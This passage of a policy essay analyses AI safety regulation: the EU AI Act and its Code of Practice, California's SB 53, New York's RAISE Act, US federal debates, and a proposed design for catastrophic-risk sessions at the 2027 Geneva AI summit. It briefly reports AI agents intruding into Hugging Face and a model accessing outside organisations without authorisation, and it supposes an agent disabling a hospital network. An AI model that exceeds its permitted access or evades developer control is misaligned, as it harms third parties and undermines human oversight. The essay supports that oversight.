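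- Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- Cyber offence covers help with large, sophisticated attacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- Harmful manipulation covers the use of a model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

Three of the four could lead to catastrophe. Manipulation fits that description less well, although a model that could deceive its overseers would also be harder to control.

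### What the drafters moved out

According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, early drafts had a broader list of core systemic risks, which included infringements of fundamental rights. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), published that March, moved these to a second category that a company had to address only if it found such a risk. The final text keeps two lists. The first contains four specified risks that every company must address. The second, as ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation that works on responsible AI, describes it, is a broad list of risk types, such as major accidents and harm to democratic processes, that companies use to look for further risks.

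Rights groups objected that the Act's own definition of systemic risk mentions fundamental rights, so the drafters had no grounds for making them secondary. They also feared that companies would seldom find risks they were not required to look for. The drafters replied that people can use a general-purpose model in many ways its developer never hears about, and that the businesses that build products on it should be responsible for those uses.

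The reply is convincing for a hiring tool, because the business that builds the tool chooses the data and decides how much weight to give the model's advice. It is weaker when the bias is already in the model and every product built on that model has the same bias. The change was still clearly a gain for work on catastrophic risk. A ten-person safety team with four compulsory subjects can study each subject properly, and no summit after Seoul produced a list this specific.

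### Who signed

More than two dozen companies, none of them Chinese, had signed the Code by the start of August 2025. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral, which had not published the framework it promised in Seoul.

xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It said that other parts of the Act and the Code would harm innovation, and called the copyright provisions overreach. If the Code had been a single text, the company would probably have refused all of it. A separate chapter can therefore attract a developer that supports work on catastrophic risk but dislikes the rest of the agenda.

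Meta refused to sign any chapter, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. A similar refusal in Seoul would have left the company with no obligations, but under the Act it changes only how the company proves compliance. Article 55, as reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, requires a provider that does not follow an approved code or a European standard to show the Commission another adequate way of meeting the same duties.

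### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and order a company to correct its practices. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. A company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion could owe €600 million.

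The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 companies on 24 August. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about Article 55. The Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) describes two tracks, one on the safety of the most advanced models and the other on copyright and transparency, so the Office kept the Code's separation in its own work.

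Officials then became more outspoken. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was time for providers to get their models under control. He added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, disclosed requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of their models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), summarising Euronews, links the requests to the intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and to an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The EU AI Office had judged that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient.

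This is more than any summit has done about a specific incident. But the publicly reported steps so far are requests for information, and legal experts dispute whether the Act covers these cases. 虎嗅网's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal analysis, explains that the duties fall on providers, the companies that place models on the EU market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A developer can therefore argue that the duties had not begun if an agent escapes during an internal test of a version it never meant to sell.

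The Safety and Security chapter treats testing as part of a model's whole life, so the record of an internal test matters to a regulator once the company releases the model or a close relative of it. This would not help with a powerful model that a company keeps for its own research. Legislators wrote the Act when the main danger seemed to come from products, but companies now keep some of their most advanced models for internal use. Mahoney and Thelen would call this mismatch between a law and changed circumstances "drift".

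Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the July intrusion from a company's blog post. He wanted the AI Office to use its powers more actively, according to 高 (2026), *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. His complaint is a fair criticism of the system, though the Office did not yet have its powers when the incident became public.

### What the Digital Omnibus left alone

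The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act that took effect on 27 July 2026, tested the separate track. Legislators delayed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. They also banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

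The Omnibus amendments did not postpone enforcement against general-purpose models, which began on schedule six days later. The consolidated text of Article 51 on the AI Act Service Desk marks no changes from the Omnibus, so the 10^25 FLOP presumption also remains in force.

Here the broad part of the agenda was delayed by 16 months while the part concerned with catastrophic risk stayed on schedule, the reverse of what happened at the summits. The separate chapter made this possible because legislators could postpone one set of duties without changing the other, but it was probably not the only reason. The duties for general-purpose models already applied, they affected few companies, and the AI Office could enforce them itself. High-risk rules depend much more on national authorities. 高 reports that by March 2026 only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which office would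 serve as their single point of contact.

The delay also undermined the drafters' reply to the rights groups. The drafters had moved discrimination out of the core list partly because businesses further down the chain would deal with it, but many of those businesses now have until the end of 2027 to do so. A designer who narrows a safety track by leaving other harms to other rules should check that those rules are in force. Otherwise, the people who care about those harms will have good reason to oppose the track.

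### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law on 29 September 2025. New York's RAISE Act followed in December, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments in March 2026 that brought it much closer to SB 53. Both laws focus on catastrophic risk. The law firm Goodwin (2025) contrasts SB 53's focus with more immediate concerns such as bias, misinformation and privacy.

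The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines catastrophic risk by a number. A frontier model must be foreseeably likely to contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also come about in one of three ways:

- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
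- The model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

New York uses the same definition, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The definition leaves companies much less room to decide what counts than the undefined word "severe" did in the Seoul commitments. Under these laws, insecure code or offensive language counts as a catastrophic risk only if it could plausibly lead to one of the three kinds of disaster.

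| | EU | California | New York |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training compute | Over 10^25 operations (presumption) | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations |
| Revenue needed for the full duties | None | Over $500 million | $500 million |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | From 2 days, under the Code | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
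| Status in December 2026 | Enforceable since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

California requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. They must also send the state a regular summary, normally every three months, of the risks from using their models internally. This requirement covers some of what the EU may have missed. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, and employees who work on these risks are protected if they report a danger.

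However, the states require much less than the EU does. According to a California Legislature analysis, SB 53 sets no particular standard and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage the risks. A developer with poor safeguards could comply by describing them accurately. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.005% of the year's total, so the publicity would probably hurt more.

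SB 53 also defines a reportable incident narrowly. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception counts only if a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI could argue that the Hugging Face intrusion met none of these conditions. Legislators would learn more if developers also had to report near misses, as airlines do.

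Earlier versions of both laws had stronger provisions. One version of SB 53 required outside audits from 2030, according to a California State Assembly analysis. It also set the casualty threshold at 100, higher than in the final law, so the final definition is broader even though the duties are lighter. In New York, an earlier text barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*. DWT's account of the amended act includes no such ban. The amendments also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

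The New York amendments added one strong protection. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will monitor compliance and can write rules, and large developers must each pay a proportional share of its operating costs. A governor who loses interest in AI safety would therefore save little by cutting the office. The official text from the New York State Senate requires frameworks to describe "in detail" how a developer handles each subject, and the office could write rules explaining how much detail is enough. A bill introduced in May 2026 would require the office to set minimum standards for the frameworks, but Legilist's *S 10456* (2026) lists it as still in committee.

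### Federal pre-emption

The most direct threat to both laws is pre-emption, in which Congress overrides state laws with a federal one. SB 53 states that it does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

Republicans in Congress tried and failed to block state AI laws in 2025. On 11 December that year, President Trump signed an executive order that told federal agencies to challenge state laws that obstructed a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The administration's later policy framework called on Congress to pre-empt state rules on AI development. DWT thought the California and New York laws could be prime targets.

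An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and both statutes still stood a year later. New York created its office after the order. A president who opposes these laws needs a court or a majority in Congress to override them, while a summit host can drop a safety track by leaving it off the programme.

Both states also prepared for a federal law that might help. A developer can meet the state's incident-reporting duties by following a federal standard that the state has found to be at least as strict. This avoids duplicate paperwork without weakening the duties, and other states could copy the provision.

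### Amodei's outline and the charge of regulatory capture

The United States still had no federal law on catastrophic risk in December 2026. In September, Basu (2026) wrote in *Washington's AI paralysis* that a consensus that year was almost unimaginable. Mills (2026) reported in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill that same month to create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. At the maximum rate, the penalty for a single violation would exceed California's maximum on the fifth day.

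On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published his own outline, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). It proposes five elements. Stanton (2026) describes them in more detail in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*.

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they begin to train a frontier model or use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
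- Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and other national security risks. The government could block a release or an internal training run if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
- A waiting period would stop a much more capable model from immediately helping to build its successor. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, give its length as 60 to 90 days.
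- The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

The power over internal training would close the gap that the July intrusion exposed in the EU. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, says that this power and the limit on the pace of progress together come close to a licence to train. For the last element, Amodei now prefers capability thresholds to a cap on computing power, because thresholds would let a company move faster by making its models safer. He also wants federal law to be mainly a floor that states could go beyond, and does not want compliance to protect a company from lawsuits.

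All five elements of the outline concern frontier models, which makes it a fully separate safety track, but it may become part of a broader bill. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and Senate leaders have promised comprehensive AI legislation. Shobita Parthasarathy, a public policy professor quoted by Stanton, hopes for progress on data privacy as well. A broad bill could attract more votes, but negotiators could then trade a testing requirement for a privacy clause. Any bill also has to survive a likely presidential veto, as Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, and overriding one takes two thirds of both chambers. Sponsors could protect the safety provisions by putting them in a separate title with its own budget and start date, or in a separate bill.

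David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a big company shapes rules to suit itself. He argued that compliance costs are fixed, so big laboratories can afford them but companies that make many small custom models cannot. Fixed costs do take a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. If compliance costs $10 million a year, it takes 2% of the revenue of a company that earns $500 million and 0.05% of one that earns $20 billion. Anthropic also has an obvious interest in rules that its rivals would find harder to meet.

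The charge fits the existing state laws poorly. DWT notes that companies that only use other developers' models, or build applications on them, are not frontier developers. A small company that trains a frontier model has to publish basic facts about it and report critical incidents, but does not need a framework. Amodei's plan would need a similar exemption, and its licensing powers would make a badly written exemption more harmful. But exempting small companies completely would be a mistake. VandeHei and Allen mention the danger from smaller models that anyone can download and customise, and the California legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models behind the frontier might one day pose catastrophic risks.

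*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks has suggested product liability as an alternative to an approval regime. Victims can sue a company for the harm its product causes, which gives developers a reason to prevent ordinary accidents without requiring approval of their models. Liability works less well for catastrophes. A company with $5 billion in assets cannot pay for $200 billion in damage, so the remaining $195 billion does not deter it. After a lasting loss of control over AI, there might also be no court able to award damages.

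### How a law loses its force

The EU and the two states all rely on training compute, which is easy to measure but a poor long-term guide to danger. Suppose developers need half as much computing power each year to reach a given capability. A dangerous ability that takes 10^26 operations in 2026 would take 2.5 × 10^25 in 2028, below the American thresholds but still above the European one. By 2030 it would take about 6 × 10^24, below all three thresholds. Meanwhile, the largest companies will train many more models above the thresholds, and a regulator with the same staff will have less time for each.

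The EU has the best protection against this kind of drift. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and the Commission can do so without a new act of parliament. In California, the Department of Technology must review the definitions every year from January 2027, but it can only recommend changes, and a legislature busy with data centres could ignore them. It would be safer for the recommended definitions to take effect after 90 days unless legislators vote against them.

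A company can also weaken its framework without any change to the statute. SB 53 prohibits a large developer from violating its own framework, but lets it change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. After Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, the law still required it to publish a framework, but not to restore the promise. New York's proposed minimum standards would prevent the worst cases, because a company could not weaken its policy below the level the regulator had set.

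Companies can also influence legal thresholds before legislators write them. In October Politico obtained a draft proposal in which Anthropic suggested that the government should be able to block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). These numbers closely follow SB 53, which uses them to determine which risks a company must describe. They would be much harder to meet as a condition for blocking a model, because a regulator might have to show before release that a disaster of that size was likely. A legislator who borrows a definition from a disclosure law should therefore set the standard of proof separately, and could require the developer to show that the risk is acceptably low.

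## A worked example: protecting catastrophic risk at the 2027 Geneva summit

Switzerland hosts the next AI summit and still has time to decide how much of the programme to devote to catastrophic risk. The design in this section is an illustration, not Swiss policy.

### What Switzerland has decided

The summit will take place on 21 and 22 June 2027 at Palexpo, an exhibition centre in Geneva, under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), from BAKOM, the Swiss communications office, lists two priorities: AI as a driver of prosperity and progress for all, and its trustworthy, responsible and safe use. The second could cover catastrophic risk but does not guarantee it a place on the agenda, and the word "use" is a poor fit for dangers that arise in a developer's own tests, as the Hugging Face intrusion did.

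On 12 August 2026 the Swiss government, the Federal Council, appointed Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the physics laboratory CERN, as its delegate for the summit. She coordinates the preparations and can propose initiatives and outcomes. The Federal Council (2026) put the cost of the main event at about CHF 6 million and promised that sponsors would not influence the official agenda. A foundation that cares about AI safety therefore can't buy a session, but it could help pay for one that the organisers had already reserved.

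The Geneva summit's budget is small. In internal papers released as *Austragung eines KI-Gipfels in der Schweiz* (2026), the Swiss communications and foreign ministries (UVEK and EDA) estimated that Britain spent about CHF 43 million on its summit and France about CHF 11 million. They recommended inviting ministers rather than heads of government, who would add several million francs in security and protocol costs. The Federal Council ruled out extra money from the general federal budget, and the ministries have to find the staff internally.

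Albert Rösti, the minister in charge, described the summit's main aim as showing that Switzerland offers the best basis for investing in AI projects, according to Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026). La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reports that when he spoke for about forty countries at the UN's Global Dialogue in July, the threats he named were arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and weakened institutions.

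Schurter (2026), in *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung*, reported in October that members from every group in the Swiss parliament had called for global AI risks to be at the centre of the summit. Linda De Ventura, a Social Democrat, and 14 colleagues proposed in a motion that the summit be used to start work on a binding international agreement on severe risks. Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026) reported that the Federal Council partly shared their concern but opposed the motion. Twelve days later, Gerhard Andrey, a Green member, wrote in *Parldigi direkt* (2026) that the Federal Council now supported a separate motion from all the groups for a more ambitious summit and the money to pay for it.

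The organisers had apparently not published a programme of sessions by early December.

### What participants have asked for

GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace Foundation's *Shaping Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy* (2026) brings together a roundtable of 42 people, held on 1 April, and 55 written submissions. The organisers found five priorities:

- trusted infrastructure
- practical governance tools
- AI literacy and adoption
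- human rights and humanitarian concerns
- access and skills for smaller states

The contributors' list does not include catastrophic risk. Some people at the roundtable wanted to move the debate away from "risk rhetoric" towards resilience. But several submissions asked for things a safety track could supply, such as formats for reporting incidents and protocols for attacking a model to find its weaknesses. Many of the contributors work for Swiss companies and universities, and all chose to take part, so their list is a weak guide to what foreign ministers will want.

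The Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* (2026) describes an online workshop on 6 May with more than 65 participants from five regions. Every regional group put human rights first. Participants wanted the summit to address present harms, including biometric surveillance and data centres' use of energy and water, as well as frontier risks. They also asked the hosts to pay for travel, help with visas and keep a public register of commitments, each with a named owner and a date. Swiss officials said they wanted continuity between summits and were considering how to make the series more permanent.

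People in both consultations were tired of declarations that nobody follows up. Their frustration is useful to anyone designing a safeguard, because work on catastrophic risk has had the same problem since Seoul.

### Setting the aim and choosing an owner

The protected aim could read: "By 21 December 2027, at least 12 governments will have published what they will do if a frontier model gives non-state actors meaningful help with a chemical or biological weapon, or can evade human oversight." Ministers named both dangers in Seoul and planned thresholds for them, so in Geneva they would be completing work they had already started.

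A government could meet this aim with an empty sentence such as "We will consult our partners." An answer should therefore count only if it names an authority, an action and a time limit, as in "The ministry will ask the developer to suspend the release within seven days."

The register of these answers is the summit's one safety deliverable, and its follow-up date is 21 December, six months after the summit opens. A four-person secretariat with a mandate until the end of 2030 should chase the governments that miss that date. Five governments should fund it equally, and no more than two of them should be past, current or future hosts. The secretariat would be better suited to this work than the informal "troika" that UVEK and EDA describe, in which the last, current and next hosts work together. The troika's membership changes with every summit, and a host that wanted to drop a subject would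 be one of its three members.

The core session needs the countries with frontier developers, but others should be able to attend. Velasco's two-track proposal listed 15 countries and the EU as likely members of a group on advanced AI. Adding Switzerland, the host, would make 17. Ten more seats could go to countries from regions with few members, and three to scientists from the International AI Safety Report, the UN panel and the network of testing institutes, for a total of 30. Developers would attend the first hour to answer questions, then leave while governments discussed what to do.

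By the end of January 2027, the organisers should publish how they will measure success. Four numbers would be enough: hours held on the two dangers, staff in post, answers received, and answers that qualify. Someone outside the Swiss government should compile them.

They should also publish what evidence would change the allocation. The next summit could halve the number of sessions if another body took over the register and got 12 adequate answers, or if two successive editions of the International AI Safety Report found that the evidence for both dangers had weakened. The number should rise by half if two testing institutes independently found that a model had reached either threshold. A quiet year, a new theme or a fall in public concern would not be a reason to cut sessions. The five funders would decide by a majority of four and publish their reasons.

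### Two designs

The first design reserves separate sessions for catastrophic risk. The second requires every session to spend some time on it, with reviewers who check the plans beforehand and an auditor who checks what happened.

Every figure in the table is an assumption. The summit is assumed to have 40 one-hour official sessions, and ministers to meet together for six hours. A full-time employee costs CHF 180,000 a year, and the staff start in January.

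| | Ring-fenced | Integrated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Official sessions | 6 of the 40 | 15 minutes in each of the 40 |
| Ministers' joint time | 2 of the 6 hours | 10 minutes in each of the 6 hours |
| Total time | 8 hours | 11 hours |
| Staff before the summit | 5 | 3 |
| Cost up to the summit | CHF 600,000 | CHF 300,000 |
| Yearly cost afterwards | CHF 1 million, from five governments | CHF 200,000, from each host |

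The ring-fenced design would cost CHF 600,000, a tenth of the estimated budget, with CHF 450,000 for salaries and CHF 150,000 for travel and translation. The integrated design would cost half as much and nominally provide three more hours. If half the chairs skipped their 15 minutes and ministers did the same with their ten, 5.5 hours would be left. Fifteen minutes is also too short for most discussions of whether a safeguard works.

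### Three shocks

Of the three shocks, only a change of host is already scheduled. Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026) reports that the United Arab Emirates is due to take over in 2028. The new host may have other priorities. If it drops catastrophic risk completely, the ring-fenced design loses its eight hours and, with them, the best chance to get ministers into a room. But the December 2027 deadline will have passed by then, and the secretariat will have money for more than two further years and can still publish the names of governments that have not answered. Under the integrated design, the host employs the reviewers and the auditor, so the same decision would end both the sessions and the checks. The host could also keep the rule but stop enforcing it, which outsiders would be slow to notice.

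The integrated design works better if a major power threatens to leave. Suppose the United States objects in March to publishing what it would do about a dangerous model. It endorsed the Delhi declaration, which imposed no obligations on it, and would probably accept ten minutes an hour on safety for the same reason. Under the ring-fenced design, it would have to publish a specific answer, which gives it a reason to leave. If it left, 16 of the original 17 governments would remain, so 12 answers would still be possible, and there would still be at least four of the five funders. But the summit would lose the government best placed to act on the leading American models. The organisers could reduce this risk by letting a country join the technical work without publishing an answer. The United States has stayed in the network of testing institutes on similar terms.

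Suppose that an AI agent disables part of a country's hospital network on 14 June, a week before the summit. The ring-fenced team has five people who know the subject, and ministers already have two hours set aside. The incident could fill all of that time and leave none for biological weapons. A rule limiting any one incident to half of the eight hours would prevent this. The integrated team has three people and five working days, or 15 days of work. If briefing each chair takes half a day, they can reach 30 of the 40 and do nothing else that week. But officials who run hospitals and power grids would hear about the incident in their own sessions, where they might act on it.

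The ring-fenced design is the better choice for Geneva, mainly because the host will certainly change, whereas the other two shocks may never happen. The organisers could borrow from the integrated design by adding a question on catastrophic misuse to the two or three sessions where it matters most, such as those on access to open models, which would need one reviewer instead of three.

### What the others lose and what they could get

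If the five priorities from the Swiss consultation shared the 40 one-hour sessions equally, each would have eight. Ring-fencing six sessions for catastrophic risk would leave each priority with 6.8. The integrated design would take more time from them, because losing a quarter of an hour from every session would take two of each priority's eight hours. It would also require 40 organisers to prepare material on a subject that most of them don't know.

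The loss of ministers' time is harder to make up. The ring-fenced design gives a third of that time to two dangers that many delegations consider remote. The organisers could guarantee another two hours to access and human rights, and keep the remaining two hours for the host's own subjects. Supporters of each subject would then have a reason to defend the whole arrangement, since reopening it would put their own hours at risk.

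The register is probably the best offer. Participants in the Global Network Initiative workshop asked for one, and it could cover promises on computing power, skills and human rights as well as safety. It would need a separate post, at about CHF 180,000 a year. Otherwise the safety staff would end up running the register, which would take time away from their safety work and cause the dilution the secretariat was meant to prevent.

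Paying for travel is cheaper. Bringing two people from each of the ten additional countries, at an assumed CHF 5,000 per person, would cost CHF 100,000, which fits inside the ring-fenced budget. These delegates should also be able to put findings on the core session's agenda.

Location is another drawback, because ministers will have many other events to attend. The summit will run alongside the International Telecommunication Union's AI for Good summit, according to the Social Science Research Council's *Geneva AI Summit 2027*, and UVEK and EDA note that this yearly event draws more than 5,000 people. Many specialists will therefore be in Geneva anyway, which saves on travel. To make it easier for ministers to attend, the organisers should hold the core session when no other ministerial meeting is running.

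### What has to come first

From early December 2026 there are about 28 weeks until the summit. An order of work might be:

- **31 January 2027:** The organisers reserve the sessions and publish the measures.
- **31 March:** Five governments sign the funding agreement, and testing institutes finish a draft test for each of the two dangers.
- **3 and 4 May:** Governments meet in New York for the UN's second Global Dialogue, for which the UN panel's next report is due. The team then has seven weeks to correct its drafts.
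- **22 June:** Ministers agree on the two thresholds.
- **21 December:** Governments' answers are due.
- **2028:** The secretariat reports on who answered, whether or not the new host gives it a session.

The institutes could do the drafting at one of the official "Road to Geneva" preparatory events. The organisers have already approved C4DT's *AI Sovereignty* (2026), an event about dependence on American and Chinese AI, so a workshop on thresholds would not be an odd request.

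The order matters because most of the devices are of little use alone. Scientists can publish a report without anyone's help, but ministers can't act on a threshold until somebody has a test for it, and testers can't run the test unless developers give them access to the model. The EU can then order a developer to correct its practices, while a country with no such law can only ask. Governments also can't plan a response without knowing what the developer itself intends to do, and eight companies never published the safety frameworks they promised in Seoul.

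Funding is the part most likely to be delayed. If the five governments have not signed by the end of March, the British institute, which already coordinates the network, could lend two people to keep the register until they sign. This would make the project dependent on one country again, so the arrangement should end after a year. If the tests are late, ministers could still agree in June on who must respond to a dangerous model and how quickly. The institutes could then supply the exact thresholds by September.

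A red line should wait, because ministers could not settle its definition in two hours. Legislation can start sooner, because a government that has published its answer in December 2027 already has the outline of a bill. Inside IT's *Parlamentarische Gruppe KI formiert sich* (2026) reports that 30 members of the Swiss parliament formed a group on AI in October, ahead of a consultation on the country's AI rules. The group could begin by asking for Switzerland's answer.
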